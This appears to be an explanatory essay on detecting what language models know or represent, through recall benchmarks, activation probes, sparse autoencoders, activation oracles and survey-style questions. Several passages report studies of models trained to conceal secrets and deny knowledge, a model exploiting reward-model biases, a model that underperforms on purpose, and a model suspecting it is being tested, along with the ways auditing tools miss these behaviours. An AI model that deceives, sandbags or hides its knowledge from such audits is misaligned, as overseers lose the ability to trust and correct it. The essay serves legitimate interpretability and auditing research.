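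Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two tests with the passage. They count it as known only if the model passes all four of the other questions. They reason that one success is enough to show that the fact is stored, but that someone who knows it should be able to answer however the question is asked. They test knowledge both with and without thinking (reasoning that the model writes before its answer), but always test encoding without it.

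The combinations give five profiles. Their opening example is the fact that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester, and a model could have any of the five profiles for it:

- Encoding failure: the model can't complete the passage about the gig, and it fails at least one of the questions even with thinking.
- Recall failure: it completes the passage but, even with thinking, fails at least one question, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk.
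- Direct recall: it completes the passage and answers all four questions immediately.
- Recall with thinking: it completes the passage but answers all four questions only after writing, for example, what it remembers about the band's early days in Manchester.
- Inference without encoding: it can't complete the passage, but it reasons that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk often hosted new bands there, and so reaches the right answers.

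The table gives the percentage of facts with each profile for five of the 13 models.

| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | 1.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Recall failure | 10.9 | 12.2 | 19.6 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Recall with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 10.3 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Direct recall | 72.2 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
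| Inference without encoding | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 had encoded 95%. But without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. The small Gemma model failed mostly because it had never encoded the facts. So a wrong answer is much better evidence of missing knowledge when it comes from a small model than from a large one, at least for facts from Wikipedia.

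Thinking recovered 58% of the facts that Gemini 3 Pro had encoded but failed to recall, and 64% of such facts for GPT-5. Across all the models trained to think, it recovered 40 to 65% of these facts, compared with less than 20% of facts that a model hadn't encoded. Thinking also made these models give correct answers more consistently, so it did more than add variety that gave them extra chances to be right. For the Gemma models, which Calderon and colleagues only prompted to reason step by step, thinking made a correct answer more likely to turn up at least once but less likely to turn up every time.

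### How much of the gap comes from the definitions?

The difference between the two standards would produce a gap by itself. Imagine a model that gets no help from the passage and has a 90% chance of passing each test question, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of the two encoding tests with probability 1 − 0.1², or 99%, and all four knowledge questions with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The strongest models' results are close to these figures.

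Real failures aren't independent, since a model that fails one question about a fact is more likely to fail another. But the example shows that we can't infer from "98% encoded and 72% known" alone how much harder it is for a model to recall a fact without the passage.

The same problem affects a comparison between popular and obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Among the encoded facts, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the obscure ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store obscure facts but have trouble accessing them. That may be right, but requiring success on all four questions magnifies small differences in reliability. If the chance of passing each question fell from 95% to 88%, the share of facts known would fall from 81% to 60%,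 while the share encoded would barely change.

Comparing the two directions is fairer, because each has two questions and the same standard. For encoded facts, GPT-5 passed both questions in the original direction 83% of the time and both reversed questions 74% of the time. When the models could choose from four options, reversed questions were no harder than the others. A model may therefore recognize "Oasis" as the answer to the question about the Boardwalk even when it can't come up with the name.

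In the larger models, only 15 to 30% of the recall failures without thinking involved both directions. In the rest, the model passed both questions in one direction, which affects what the failure shows about belief. If a model reliably says that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, we would normally say that it affirms the proposition, even if it can't name the band when given only the club. An evaluator who asks whether Marsh is married to Paul Orton supplies both names, so recognition is more relevant there than recall. However, such questions are easier to answer correctly by guessing.

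### Could the passage give the answer away?

A hundred words of context might let a model work out an answer it never stored. If a passage describes a Manchester band looking for its first booking in the early 1990s, someone who knew the city's clubs could guess the Boardwalk. One of the benchmark's questions asks what condition left a girl named Erika Nordby without a heartbeat for two hours. If the passage mentioned that she was found in the snow, hypothermia would be an easy guess.

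Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by having Gemini 2.5 Pro select facts that were hard to guess from the preceding text, and by testing encoding without thinking so that models couldn't reason their way to the answer in writing. They also tried stricter thresholds, and even when nearly every answer had to be correct, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts. Lucky guesses from random sampling are therefore an unlikely explanation, but a model can still make the same good guess eight times in a row.

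The smallest Gemma model passed an encoding test for only 14% of the facts, so the passages don't make the answers obvious to every model. But a stronger model has more background knowledge to guess with. A useful control would use similar passages about events that took place after a model's training ended. The model couldn't have encoded those facts, so its success rate would measure how often it can guess correctly from the passage. Without such a control, the 95 to 98% is best read as the share of facts that the strongest models can either retrieve or infer from the passage.

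The test can also miss facts that a model has encoded. Calderon and colleagues accept that this may explain some cases of "inference without encoding". They used Wikipedia because models are probably trained on it, so the passage resembles something the model has read. But if the model learned about Marsh's husband from a concert program that the evaluators have never seen, they can't give it a passage resembling that program.

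### Is hidden knowledge waiting for a better prompt?

Calderon and colleagues suggest, in another reading of *Inside-Out*, that a model may be able to express knowledge in the right context even when that knowledge seems accessible only through its activations. They cite Jiang and colleagues for the same idea. If so, a model that never gives "Volvo Buses" as an answer might produce it at once at the end of a paragraph about the history of Swedish coaches.

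*Inside-Out* doesn't rule out that a different prompt might produce answers the model failed to give. All 1,000 answers to a question came from the same prompt, and so from one distribution. If that distribution gives the right answer almost no probability, another thousand draws won't help much. Gekhman and colleagues define external knowledge as the best that any external method could achieve, but they could try only a few methods. They also used a single wording of each question, although their definition calls for averaging over paraphrases.

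But the two papers tested different models on different facts, so the success of long passages with GPT-5 doesn't show that they would have worked with Gemma 2 9B. A direct test would take the 7.2% of questions where the probe ranked first a correct answer that the model almost never generated, and give the model a passage leading up to that answer. If the model completed the passage correctly, that would show that a prompt can draw out the knowledge. If it failed, but the probe still ranked the right answer above decoys, that would be stronger evidence that the model has information it can use to recognize an answer but not to produce it.

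### Models trained to keep a fact back

When a model fails to answer a question about an ordinary fact, evaluators have to infer whether it knows the answer. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* avoids this problem by giving models the knowledge and training them to deny or conceal it. Besides the models with a hidden word, the paper describes two other kinds. One follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, such as to reply in Polish, but never reveals it. The other learned the user's gender from 500 examples of advice suited to that gender, none of which stated it.

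When asked directly about the user's gender, a model of the last kind replied that it had no information about it. Yet it chose between answers to gender-dependent questions about as well as the original model did when told the user's gender. Its other answers consistently depended on the fact it claimed not to have, even though a statement of ignorance would normally suggest that a model is undecided or has no attitude.

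A second language model then acted as an auditor and tried to identify each secret using various elicitation methods. When the secret-keeping models were asked directly for the secret, the best methods let the auditor identify both the encoded instructions and the user's gender over 90% of the time. The gender figure is less impressive than it sounds because the auditor had only two options. If a method revealed the gender in 80% of cases and the auditor guessed at random in the rest, the auditor would be right 90% of the time. For the instructions, the auditor had five guesses, and the researchers counted the best one.

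All the methods were largely ineffective when they asked directly for the hidden words. The researchers attribute much of this to training that strongly suppressed the secret word, and the methods worked notably better once adapted to get around the suppression. An evaluator who accepted the earlier null results would have concluded that the model had no secret, even though its hints in ordinary games were good enough to reveal the word.

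Methods that examined the models' activations usually helped the auditor, but less than the best text-based methods did. The researchers point out that a model can refuse a direct request without accessing the secret at all. The secret may then be in the parameters but absent from the activations during the refusal, so a method that reads those activations would not find it.

They also ran the kind of control missing from *Inside-Out*. They extracted the same sort of information from the original models, before the secret training, and gave it to the auditor. It didn't improve the auditor's guesses and sometimes made them worse, except with the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. So the auditor's success with the trained models came from something the secret training had added, not from a general ability to guess genders or words from a list of clues.

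Evaluators can use models like these to measure a test's sensitivity, but the result may not carry over to other models. The researchers caution that their models learned the secrets in one short round of training, and that a model might store knowledge from longer, more complex training in a more distributed form, which would be harder to find.

The auditor also had an advantage that evaluators often lack, because the researchers told it what kind of secret to look for. It knew that one model had learned the user's gender, so it only had to say which gender. Evaluators with no reason to suspect this might never have tested for it.

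## When an activation probe finds nothing, is nothing represented?

Evaluators who suspect that a model is keeping a particular secret can look for it in the model's activations instead of relying on its replies. Suppose they train an activation probe to detect whether the model represents Elena Marsh as married, and the probe finds nothing. How strongly this result supports the conclusion that the model has no view on the matter depends on how reliably the probe detects marriages that the model does represent.

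### Training and scoring a linear probe

Suppose researchers choose 1,000 people, half of them married, and run the model on a sentence about each. They record the activation vector *h* at one layer and one token, such as the last token of the person's name. In a model of moderate size, this vector might contain 4,096 numbers. The researchers set aside 200 people for testing. For the other 800, they search for weights *w* and a constant *b* that make the following number close to 1 for married people and close to 0 for everyone else:

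$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The usual procedure, logistic regression, minimizes a loss over the *n* training examples, where *y*ᵢ is 1 if person *i* is married and 0 if not:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The sum grows quickly when the probe gives confident wrong answers. The last term penalizes large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the training data.

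The researchers then apply the finished probe to the 200 people they set aside. They can report accuracy, counting any *p* above 0.5 as "married", or the AUROC, which is the share of married-unmarried pairs in which the married person gets the higher *p*. Guessing scores about 0.5 on both.

If the probe's accuracy is near 50%, the researchers have a null result. But if the probe is accurate and outputs 0.04 for Marsh, that suggests, at face value, that the model represents her as unmarried. An evaluator who reported both outcomes as "marriage not detected" would be confusing a failed search with an apparent finding about what the model represents.

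### Why a probe can miss what the model encodes

A probe's accuracy can be near 50% for several reasons even if the model represents all these marriages. One is that the researchers may have probed the wrong layer or token. A model might retrieve a person's spouse only in its middle layers, or only at a later token where the information becomes useful. Researchers therefore often train a separate probe for each layer and for several tokens.

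The model may also encode the attribute in a way that no weighted sum can recover. Suppose that, in two of the dimensions, the activations for married people lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those for unmarried people at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The product of the two numbers is 1 for married people and −1 for unmarried people, so it separates the two groups perfectly. But with equal numbers of people at the four points, logistic regression fits weights of zero and outputs 0.5 for everyone.

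To check whether a linear probe missed something encoded non-linearly, researchers can train a small neural network as a non-linear probe on the same activations. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did so for networks trained on abstract symbol-processing tasks. In one case, the linear probe scored 0.961 and the non-linear probe scored 0.969. Where the linear probe scored only 0.560, the non-linear one scored 0.525, so non-linear encoding probably didn't cause the low score.

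Too little data can also produce a null result. With 4,096 numbers per vector and only 800 people, some set of weights will almost always classify all 800 correctly, even if the labels are random. The fitted weights may therefore reflect chance patterns that don't recur in the test set. With 200 test cases, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 3.5 percentage points, so a score of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy of 56%.

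The labels are another source of error because they describe the world, which may differ from what the model represents. Suppose the model has the correct view about half of the people and no view about the rest. A probe that read those views perfectly would be right about the first half and, by chance, about half of the rest, so its accuracy would be 75%. The model may also group people differently from the labels, for example by whether they live with a partner. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that researchers can easily label the true propositions in an artificial world such as a board game, but not in most realistic cases.

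### When the probe must output a class anyway

The formula for *p* gives a number for every vector, including one that contains no information about marriage. Marsh's vector might encode that she is a musician. If most of the musicians in the training data were married, that alone could raise the weighted sum to 2.5, which gives a *p* of 0.92. This high *p* would not be evidence that the model represents whether Marsh is married.

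A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong describes a simple check for this error, the split-half test. The experimenters wrote about 4,000 invented sessions on a login page and ran a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on them. The account locks after three failed logins, and logging out resets the count. The page prints the same error after every failure, so a reader has to count failures to know whether the account is locked. The experimenters trained a linear probe to identify which of six states a session was in, such as "logged in", "two failures" or "locked".

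The probe was right 88.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a classifier that used only the words of the transcript. But the probe couldn't distinguish "two failures" from "locked". When the event counts fit both states, it picked the right one 50.8% of the time, and no layer did meaningfully better. When it was wrong, its confidence was still 79 to 93%.

These errors could mean either that the model had encoded a wrong count, which the probe read correctly, or that it had encoded no count at all. The experimenters trained two new probes on separate halves of the data and applied both to the cases that the first probe had got wrong. If the model encoded a wrong count, both probes should give the same wrong answer. If it encoded no count, each probe's answer would depend on accidents of its own training data, and the two would often disagree. They agreed on only 34% of the errors, and agreement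 did not exceed 62% for any pair of states that the first probe had confused. The experimenters concluded that the probe had been guessing and that its errors did not reflect the model's beliefs.

The test is easy to run and the reasoning is sensible, but the 34% is hard to interpret without a baseline. Two probes choosing at random between two states would give the same answer half the time and the same wrong answer a quarter of the time, so the baseline depends on which of these counts as agreement. Each probe was also trained on only half the data, which makes it noisier, so the probes might disagree even if the model does weakly represent the count.

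Agreement between probes can mislead too, because both may learn the same shortcut. The original probe showed some sign of one. It identified "two failures" correctly 82% of the time right after a failed attempt, but only 10% of the time after five to eight uneventful turns, when it usually predicted "locked". Random guessing wouldn't produce this drift. Two probes that had both learned to associate a long gap with a locked account should have agreed fairly often, so guessing may not be the whole explanation.

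Disagreement between linear probes also cannot rule out a count that the model encodes non-linearly. The split-half result is a good reason not to report that the model falsely believed the account was locked, but a weaker reason to report that the model had no count.

### Reading information or learning the task

The same experimenters also trained probes on meaningless labels that depended only on a transcript's phrasing. Probes at early layers did well on these labels, so part of their success on the real task came from memorizing templates. The experimenters therefore used layer 18 for their main results, although layer 4 had the highest accuracy.

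This kind of check comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They wanted to know whether a probe that identifies parts of speech reads them from the activations or learns the task during its own training. For comparison, they gave each distinct word a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. The word "run" might always have the label 7, for instance. A network has no reason to encode arbitrary labels like these, so they reasoned that a probe can get them right only by learning them itself. A probe's selectivity is the difference between its two scores:

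$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

For marriages, researchers could assign a random label to each profession. If the probe scored 90% on marriages and 88% on the random labels, they should suspect that it was learning about professions. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that low selectivity, meaning a small gap between the two scores, leaves it unclear whether a probe has relied on spurious features.

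Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks that predicted parts of speech with similar accuracy. With a more flexible probe, a null result is less likely to come from missing a non-linear encoding, but the probe is also more likely to learn the task by itself.

Researchers now design controls for the specific shortcuts they suspect a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would help it answer correctly when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the controls'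 by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they used information besides position.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task can come only from the probe. Its prompting method scored about 94% on parts of speech and 74% on random labels. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, the method would have been the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. One possible reason is that activations usually identify the word, which is enough to determine any label assigned to it.

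Control tasks protect mainly against false positives. To interpret a null result, researchers also need positive controls, which are attributes they know the model encodes and the probe should find.

### Changing the activations

Causal intervention can also test whether a network uses the information a probe finds. Chalmers describes an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network to play the board game Othello and used probes to read the board from its activations. When they altered the activations so that the probe read a white tile on square e4 instead of a black one, the network chose moves that suited a white tile, which showed that it was using that information.

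An intervention can also overturn a null result. Suppose researchers run the model on two texts that differ only in whether Marsh is married, and swap the whole activation vector at a token after the difference. If the model's later statements about her household change accordingly, the vectors carried the difference, even if every probe missed it. The researchers don't need to know which numbers encode her marital status, or whether the encoding is linear.

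If nothing changes, the evidence is weaker, because the model may have the same information at other tokens. Removing a single direction from the activations is even less conclusive. As its subtitle indicates, *Refit the Probe* says this does not test necessity. The information may remain along other directions, so researchers should train a new probe on the altered activations before concluding that they have removed it.

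### Gaps in a dictionary of features

A probe looks for an attribute that someone chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder produces its own list of features. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Each *d*ⱼ is a direction, and most of the coefficients *z*ⱼ are zero for any given vector. Researchers name an entry, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", by looking at the texts that activate it. But if no entry for marriage is active, the dictionary may just not have one. Chalmers cites a dictionary with 34 million entries for Claude 3 Sonnet, in which just over half of London's 32 boroughs seem to have their own entry. It would be strange to infer that the model had no concept of the other boroughs.

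Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured such gaps in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by creating artificial activations whose true features they knew. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each vector from about 20 of them. The most common directions could occur in about one vector in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Four designs of sparse autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variance in these vectors. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, and the best recovered 43%, nearly all of them among the most common.

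When every direction was equally common, the best design recovered 99.9% of them, while another recovered three out of 3,200. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found, in both theory and synthetic tests, that full recovery requires the true features to be extremely sparse. Real activations may not be sums of separate directions, so these percentages don't directly apply to them. Still, the bias toward common features suggests that a sparse autoencoder may miss a fact about an obscure cellist.

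High scores on the usual quality measures don't remove this concern. Korznikov and colleagues compared autoencoders fully trained on real models with versions that had some components fixed at or near random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for how easily researchers could interpret their features, and the fully trained ones scored 0.90.

### Tools that describe activations in words

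Other tools turn activations into sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without a question. It consists of a verbalizer, which writes the description, and a reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the activation vector from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt vector is close to the original.

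Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show that this reward has a blind spot. The reconstructor has to output a single vector, so the best it can do is aim at the average μ(*z*) of all the vectors that fit the description *z*. If every vector has length 1, the expected squared error is then

$$2 - 2\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

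Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A true description that narrows this to "east or west" is informative, but it doesn't reduce the error. The average of east and west is zero, and so is the average of all four directions, so the error is 2 with or without the description. The verbalizer may well leave this information out as a result.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) makes the related criticism that training never requires a description to rule anything out. He assumed one tool's descriptions were true and used its reconstructor to compare them with alternatives. They scored higher than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. They scored higher than versions of themselves with one false claim only 60.2% of the time, about 1.5 standard errors above chance. A description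 could therefore identify a passage about Marsh without showing whether the model represents her as married or single.

A mention isn't reliable evidence either. Lek and colleagues found that, for four released tools, more than three-quarters of the claims in the descriptions had no support in the source text or contradicted it.

What the tool finds also depends on the layer where researchers apply it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) examined a model trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Descriptions from a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned this motive, while those from a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not the motive. A sparse autoencoder likewise had features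 for particular biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the general concept.

In another experiment, the researchers used descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations to look for signs that the model suspected it was in a test. For each transcript, they described the activations at 50 random tokens of the responses. In a scenario about blackmail, the suspicion appeared less often in the descriptions than in the model's own writing. It was missing even from descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion. The researchers knew that the model had expressed the thought, so the null result meant that the method had missed it.

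Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest three reasons why a description may lack expected information: the information may be absent from the chosen activation, the evaluation may be noisy, or the information may be hard to put into words, even for a perfect verbalizer. The last reason might apply to mathematics. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* tested publicly available tools on models that solved problems without writing any steps, and found that the tools couldn't reliably reveal the reasoning. So the absence of a step from a description doesn't show that the model skipped it.

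### How often the tools find what researchers planted

Researchers can measure how sensitive these tools are by training a model to keep a secret and testing whether the tools uncover it. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that oracles beat the other interpretability methods at uncovering such secrets. But an oracle's success depends on its own training.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, planted secret words in versions of Qwen3-8B. An oracle trained on the original model's activations named the word 94% of the time in the most favorable set of models. An oracle trained on the activations of a model with the same secret succeeded only 35% of the time. The word had been in the background of every one of its training examples, so this oracle may have learned to ignore it. Linear probes could still detect the word inside the oracle, so the oracle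 encoded the word but didn't report it.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) tested an oracle on eight models with hidden goals. After a dishonest response, the researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully, filled in the answer "Yes", and gave the resulting activations to the oracle. With the threshold set to allow 2% false positives, the oracle flagged between 13% and 99% of the lies from seven of the models. For the eighth, which deliberately underperformed at mathematics, it flagged 18 of 282 lies (6%).

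The table shows how much a null result would lower a prior probability of 30% at some of these sensitivities. It assumes a specificity of 98% throughout, although only *Telling FIBS* set its threshold to achieve this.

| Tool and planted attribute | Sensitivity | Probability after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, lies of the easiest model (*Telling FIBS*) | 99% | 0.4% |
| Oracle trained on the original model, secret word (Bersia and Gaintseva) | 94% | 3% |
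| Best sparse autoencoder, artificial features (Korznikov and colleagues) | 43% | 20% |
| Oracle trained on a model with the same secret word (Bersia and Gaintseva) | 35% | 22% |
| Oracle, lies of the hardest model (*Telling FIBS*) | 6% | 29% |

So the same oracle can provide almost conclusive evidence of absence for one model and almost none for another, a difference that an average over all eight models would have hidden.

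Measured sensitivity can also overstate true sensitivity. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether descriptions mentioned a word planted in a model. In one set of models, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with other planted words. A tool that produces "book" this often will often name the planted word correctly when it is "book", even if the tool gets no information from the activations.

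Failed implanting causes the opposite error, making a detection tool look less sensitive than it is. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models with implanted hidden behaviors for testing auditing methods. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of them. To pass, a model had to show its documented behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven passed. If a tool detected the behavior in six of the 13, its sensitivity would appear to be 46%, but if all six were among the seven that passed, its sensitivity on those seven would be 86%.

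An audit can also miss things that its tools are able to detect. In *AuditBench*, tools that worked well alone often failed to help an automated investigator. The investigator did best with tools that examine only what the model writes.

### What would be missing from a log of thoughts?

Chalmers proposes a more ambitious tool, which he calls thought logging, that would list a model's beliefs, goals and credences over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

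No system could log all of a model's attitudes, since a model that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests limiting the log to occurrent attitudes, which are active at the time, or to the most significant ones, or to those that match a query. What an omission means would depend on the limit. If the log covers only occurrent attitudes and omits "Marsh is married", the model may still have that belief in its parameters without using it. Chalmers compares this to a sleeping person, who still believes that Paris is the capital of France. If the log covers only significant attitudes, the system may have found the belief and left it out as insignificant. If it contains only replies to queries and nobody asked about Marsh, the belief hasn't been tested.

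Existing tools produce something much less complete. Researchers typically need a separate probe for each proposition, so probes can't reveal beliefs that nobody anticipated. A dictionary of features can, but most of its entries are concepts rather than propositions. If the features for "Marsh" and "marriage" are both active, the model may represent her as married or as unmarried, or it may only be processing a question about whether she is married.

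### When a null result supports "unrepresented"

For a claim that the model doesn't represent Marsh's marriage, evaluators would want most of the following:

- The same tool, applied at the same layers and tokens, finds nearly all comparable attributes that the model is known to represent. If it finds all of 60, its miss rate is probably below 5%, since a tool that missed one in 20 would succeed 60 times in a row less than 5% of the time. The comparison cases should be about as obscure as Marsh, because success with celebrities may not carry over.
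- The search covers several layers and tokens, and a non-linear probe also finds nothing. The test set is large enough to exclude all but a very small effect.
- The tool doesn't report the attribute in models or texts where it is absent, so its successes on the comparison cases are not false positives.
- Swapping whole activation vectors between Marsh and people whom the model represents as married or single doesn't change what it writes about their marriages.
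- Prompts that draw out similar facts don't draw out this one.

Even then, the conclusion covers only the activations the evaluators examined, not facts that the model has in its parameters but didn't activate. A null result for "married" also doesn't rule out "denied" or "undecided", so the evaluators would have to show that their tool could detect those states too, which a two-class probe can't do.

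## Telling "no" from "no view" by asking

A two-class activation probe has to label Elena Marsh as married or unmarried, even if the model has no view about her. A test question that allows only "yes" or "no" forces the same choice on the model itself. Survey researchers faced this problem with people long before language models, and they found a simple way to measure it.

### Opinions on a law that never existed

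Around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked Americans for their opinion of the Public Affairs Act of 1975. The act didn't exist, so nobody could have had a view about it before the interview. But in a series of surveys about this and other fictitious or unknown laws, 20 to 40% of people offered an opinion, according to HuffPost. Researchers call these answers pseudo-opinions. When Bishop's team added the option "haven't thought much about this issue" in one experiment, the share of people who gave an opinion fell from 24% to 4%.

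Since nobody has a real opinion on an invented law, these figures measure the question's specificity, which rose from 76% to 96%. The increase matters a lot for real but obscure laws. Suppose 10% of people have an opinion about such a law, and all of them give it. If 24% of the others also give one, about two-thirds of the recorded opinions will be pseudo-opinions, compared with about a quarter if only 4% do.

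Pseudo-opinions aren't random. HuffPost and the polling firm YouGov repeated the experiment online with "unsure" as an option, and 15% of people still gave an opinion on repealing the act. When people were told that President Obama wanted to repeal it, 39% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats disagreed. When they were told that Republicans in Congress wanted to repeal it, 28% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans disagreed. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who asked about two obscure but real bills, concluded that people guess what a law might do and then give a reasonable opinion of the law they have imagined. So we can't count on inconsistency to expose a pseudo-opinion, because someone who answers out of party loyalty may well give the same answer next week.

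The problem extends beyond obscure bills. *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions* found that reported opinions of the USA Patriot Act, a real law that the public knew little about, varied greatly with the question's wording and response options.

Offering people a way to say they have no view also has a drawback, because someone with a weak but real opinion may take it. Van de Maat (2019) notes in *Public opinion without opinions* that there is debate about whether such filter questions improve survey data.

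### Forced choice, a way out, and free answers

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, ran something close to Bishop's comparison on language models. They showed six models 400 pairs of questions and proposed answers from GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions, and 400 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Half of the proposed answers were correct. In the forced-choice version, the models had to finish with "TRUE" or "FALSE", and they gave a verdict at least 99% of the time.

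In another version, one prompt let the models reply that they couldn't verify the answer, and a separate prompt let them reply that they couldn't refute it. With the shortest prompts, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave both replies for 51% of the SimpleQA pairs. It had given a verdict on all of these pairs under forced choice.

That doesn't make half of its verdicts pseudo-opinions. A model that is 60% confident in an answer might call it true if forced to choose, yet decline to say it has verified the answer. But an evaluator who saw only the forced verdicts couldn't tell these weak leanings from guesses.

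An open-ended question doesn't force a model to say "yes" or "no", but it can still get an answer when the model has no view. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that three chatbots, when asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, gave three different titles, all wrong. Asking for a title implies that the model may be able to give one.

They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in the autumn. The option not to answer, which worked so well in Bishop's experiment, didn't help here. One question to one model in May 2025 doesn't show how often models ignore such an instruction, and newer models may do better.

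Evaluators could test this by copying Bishop's design. They could invent 200 cellists and ask a model about their marriages using forced choice, forced choice with an "I don't know" option, and free response. Every definite answer would be a false positive. They would also need to ask about musicians whose marriages the model certainly knows, because a format that always produced "I don't know" would give no false positives but would be useless.

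### Asking about the opposite

Another approach is to ask about the opposite claim as well. A model that denies that Marsh is married should accept that she is unmarried, while a model with no view should accept neither.

Testing the negated sentence works only if the model responds properly to the "not". In 2020, Kassner and Schütze found that the language models of the time filled in the blank similarly after "X is" and "X is not". Such a model might complete both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". An evaluator who tried only the negated sentence would conclude that the model denied that birds can fly, though it would readily affirm it.

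Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that current models detect a negation when both halves of a contradiction are in the same sentence. But contradictions between separate prompts are harder to avoid, and Allen and colleagues found many in models from 2024 and 2025.

### Two questions about one statement

Allen and colleagues don't insert a "not" into the statement. They ask separately whether the model can verify it and whether the model can refute it. The reply to the verification prompt has to end with "VERIFIED" or "CANNOT VERIFY", and the reply to the refutation prompt with "REFUTED" or "CANNOT REFUTE". They send each prompt three times and take the majority reply. Let *u* be 1 if the model verifies the statement φ and 0 if it can't, and let *v* be 1 if it refutes φ and 0 if it can't. The result is the pair

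$$\zeta(\varphi) = \langle u, v \rangle$$

They reason with these pairs in Richard Angell's logic of analytic containment, but the four combinations match the values Nuel Belnap proposed in the 1970s for computers whose information may be incomplete or contradictory. As Jakl (2025) explains in *Four imprints of Belnap's useful four-valued logic in computer science*, Belnap kept "true" and "false" and added one value for having no information and another for having information both for and against a statement. The table matches each pair to Belnap's value and the corresponding state of a model.

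| Verifies it? | Refutes it? | Pair | Belnap's value | State it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | ⟨1, 0⟩ | True | Affirmed |
| No | Yes | ⟨0, 1⟩ | False | Denied |
| No | No | ⟨0, 0⟩ | Neither | Undecided or no attitude |
| Yes | Yes | ⟨1, 1⟩ | Both | Unclear, because the replies conflict |

Allen and colleagues also allow *u* and *v* to be undefined when a reply contains neither required phrase, but this never happened in 14,400 evaluations.

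In Belnap's logic, negating a statement swaps the two numbers in its pair. If "Marsh is married" has the value ⟨0, 1⟩, then "Marsh is not married" has the value ⟨1, 0⟩. But swapping the numbers in ⟨0, 0⟩ changes nothing, so negation never turns a lack of information about whether she is married into information that she isn't. An evaluator who reads "cannot verify" as "false" mistakes a lack of information for information that the statement is false.

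The paper's worked example is the statement that the discovery of America occurred in 1492. When the researchers ask the model to verify this, it replies that it can't, because there are different perspectives on who discovered America. It can't refute the statement when asked, either. The pair is therefore ⟨0, 0⟩, or "neither".

Another of their examples is the statement that penguins fly. The model can't verify this but refutes it, which gives ⟨0, 1⟩, or "false". The verification question alone would have produced "CANNOT VERIFY" for both this statement and the one about 1492. Only the refutation question shows that the model rejects the statement about penguins but neither verifies nor refutes the one about 1492.

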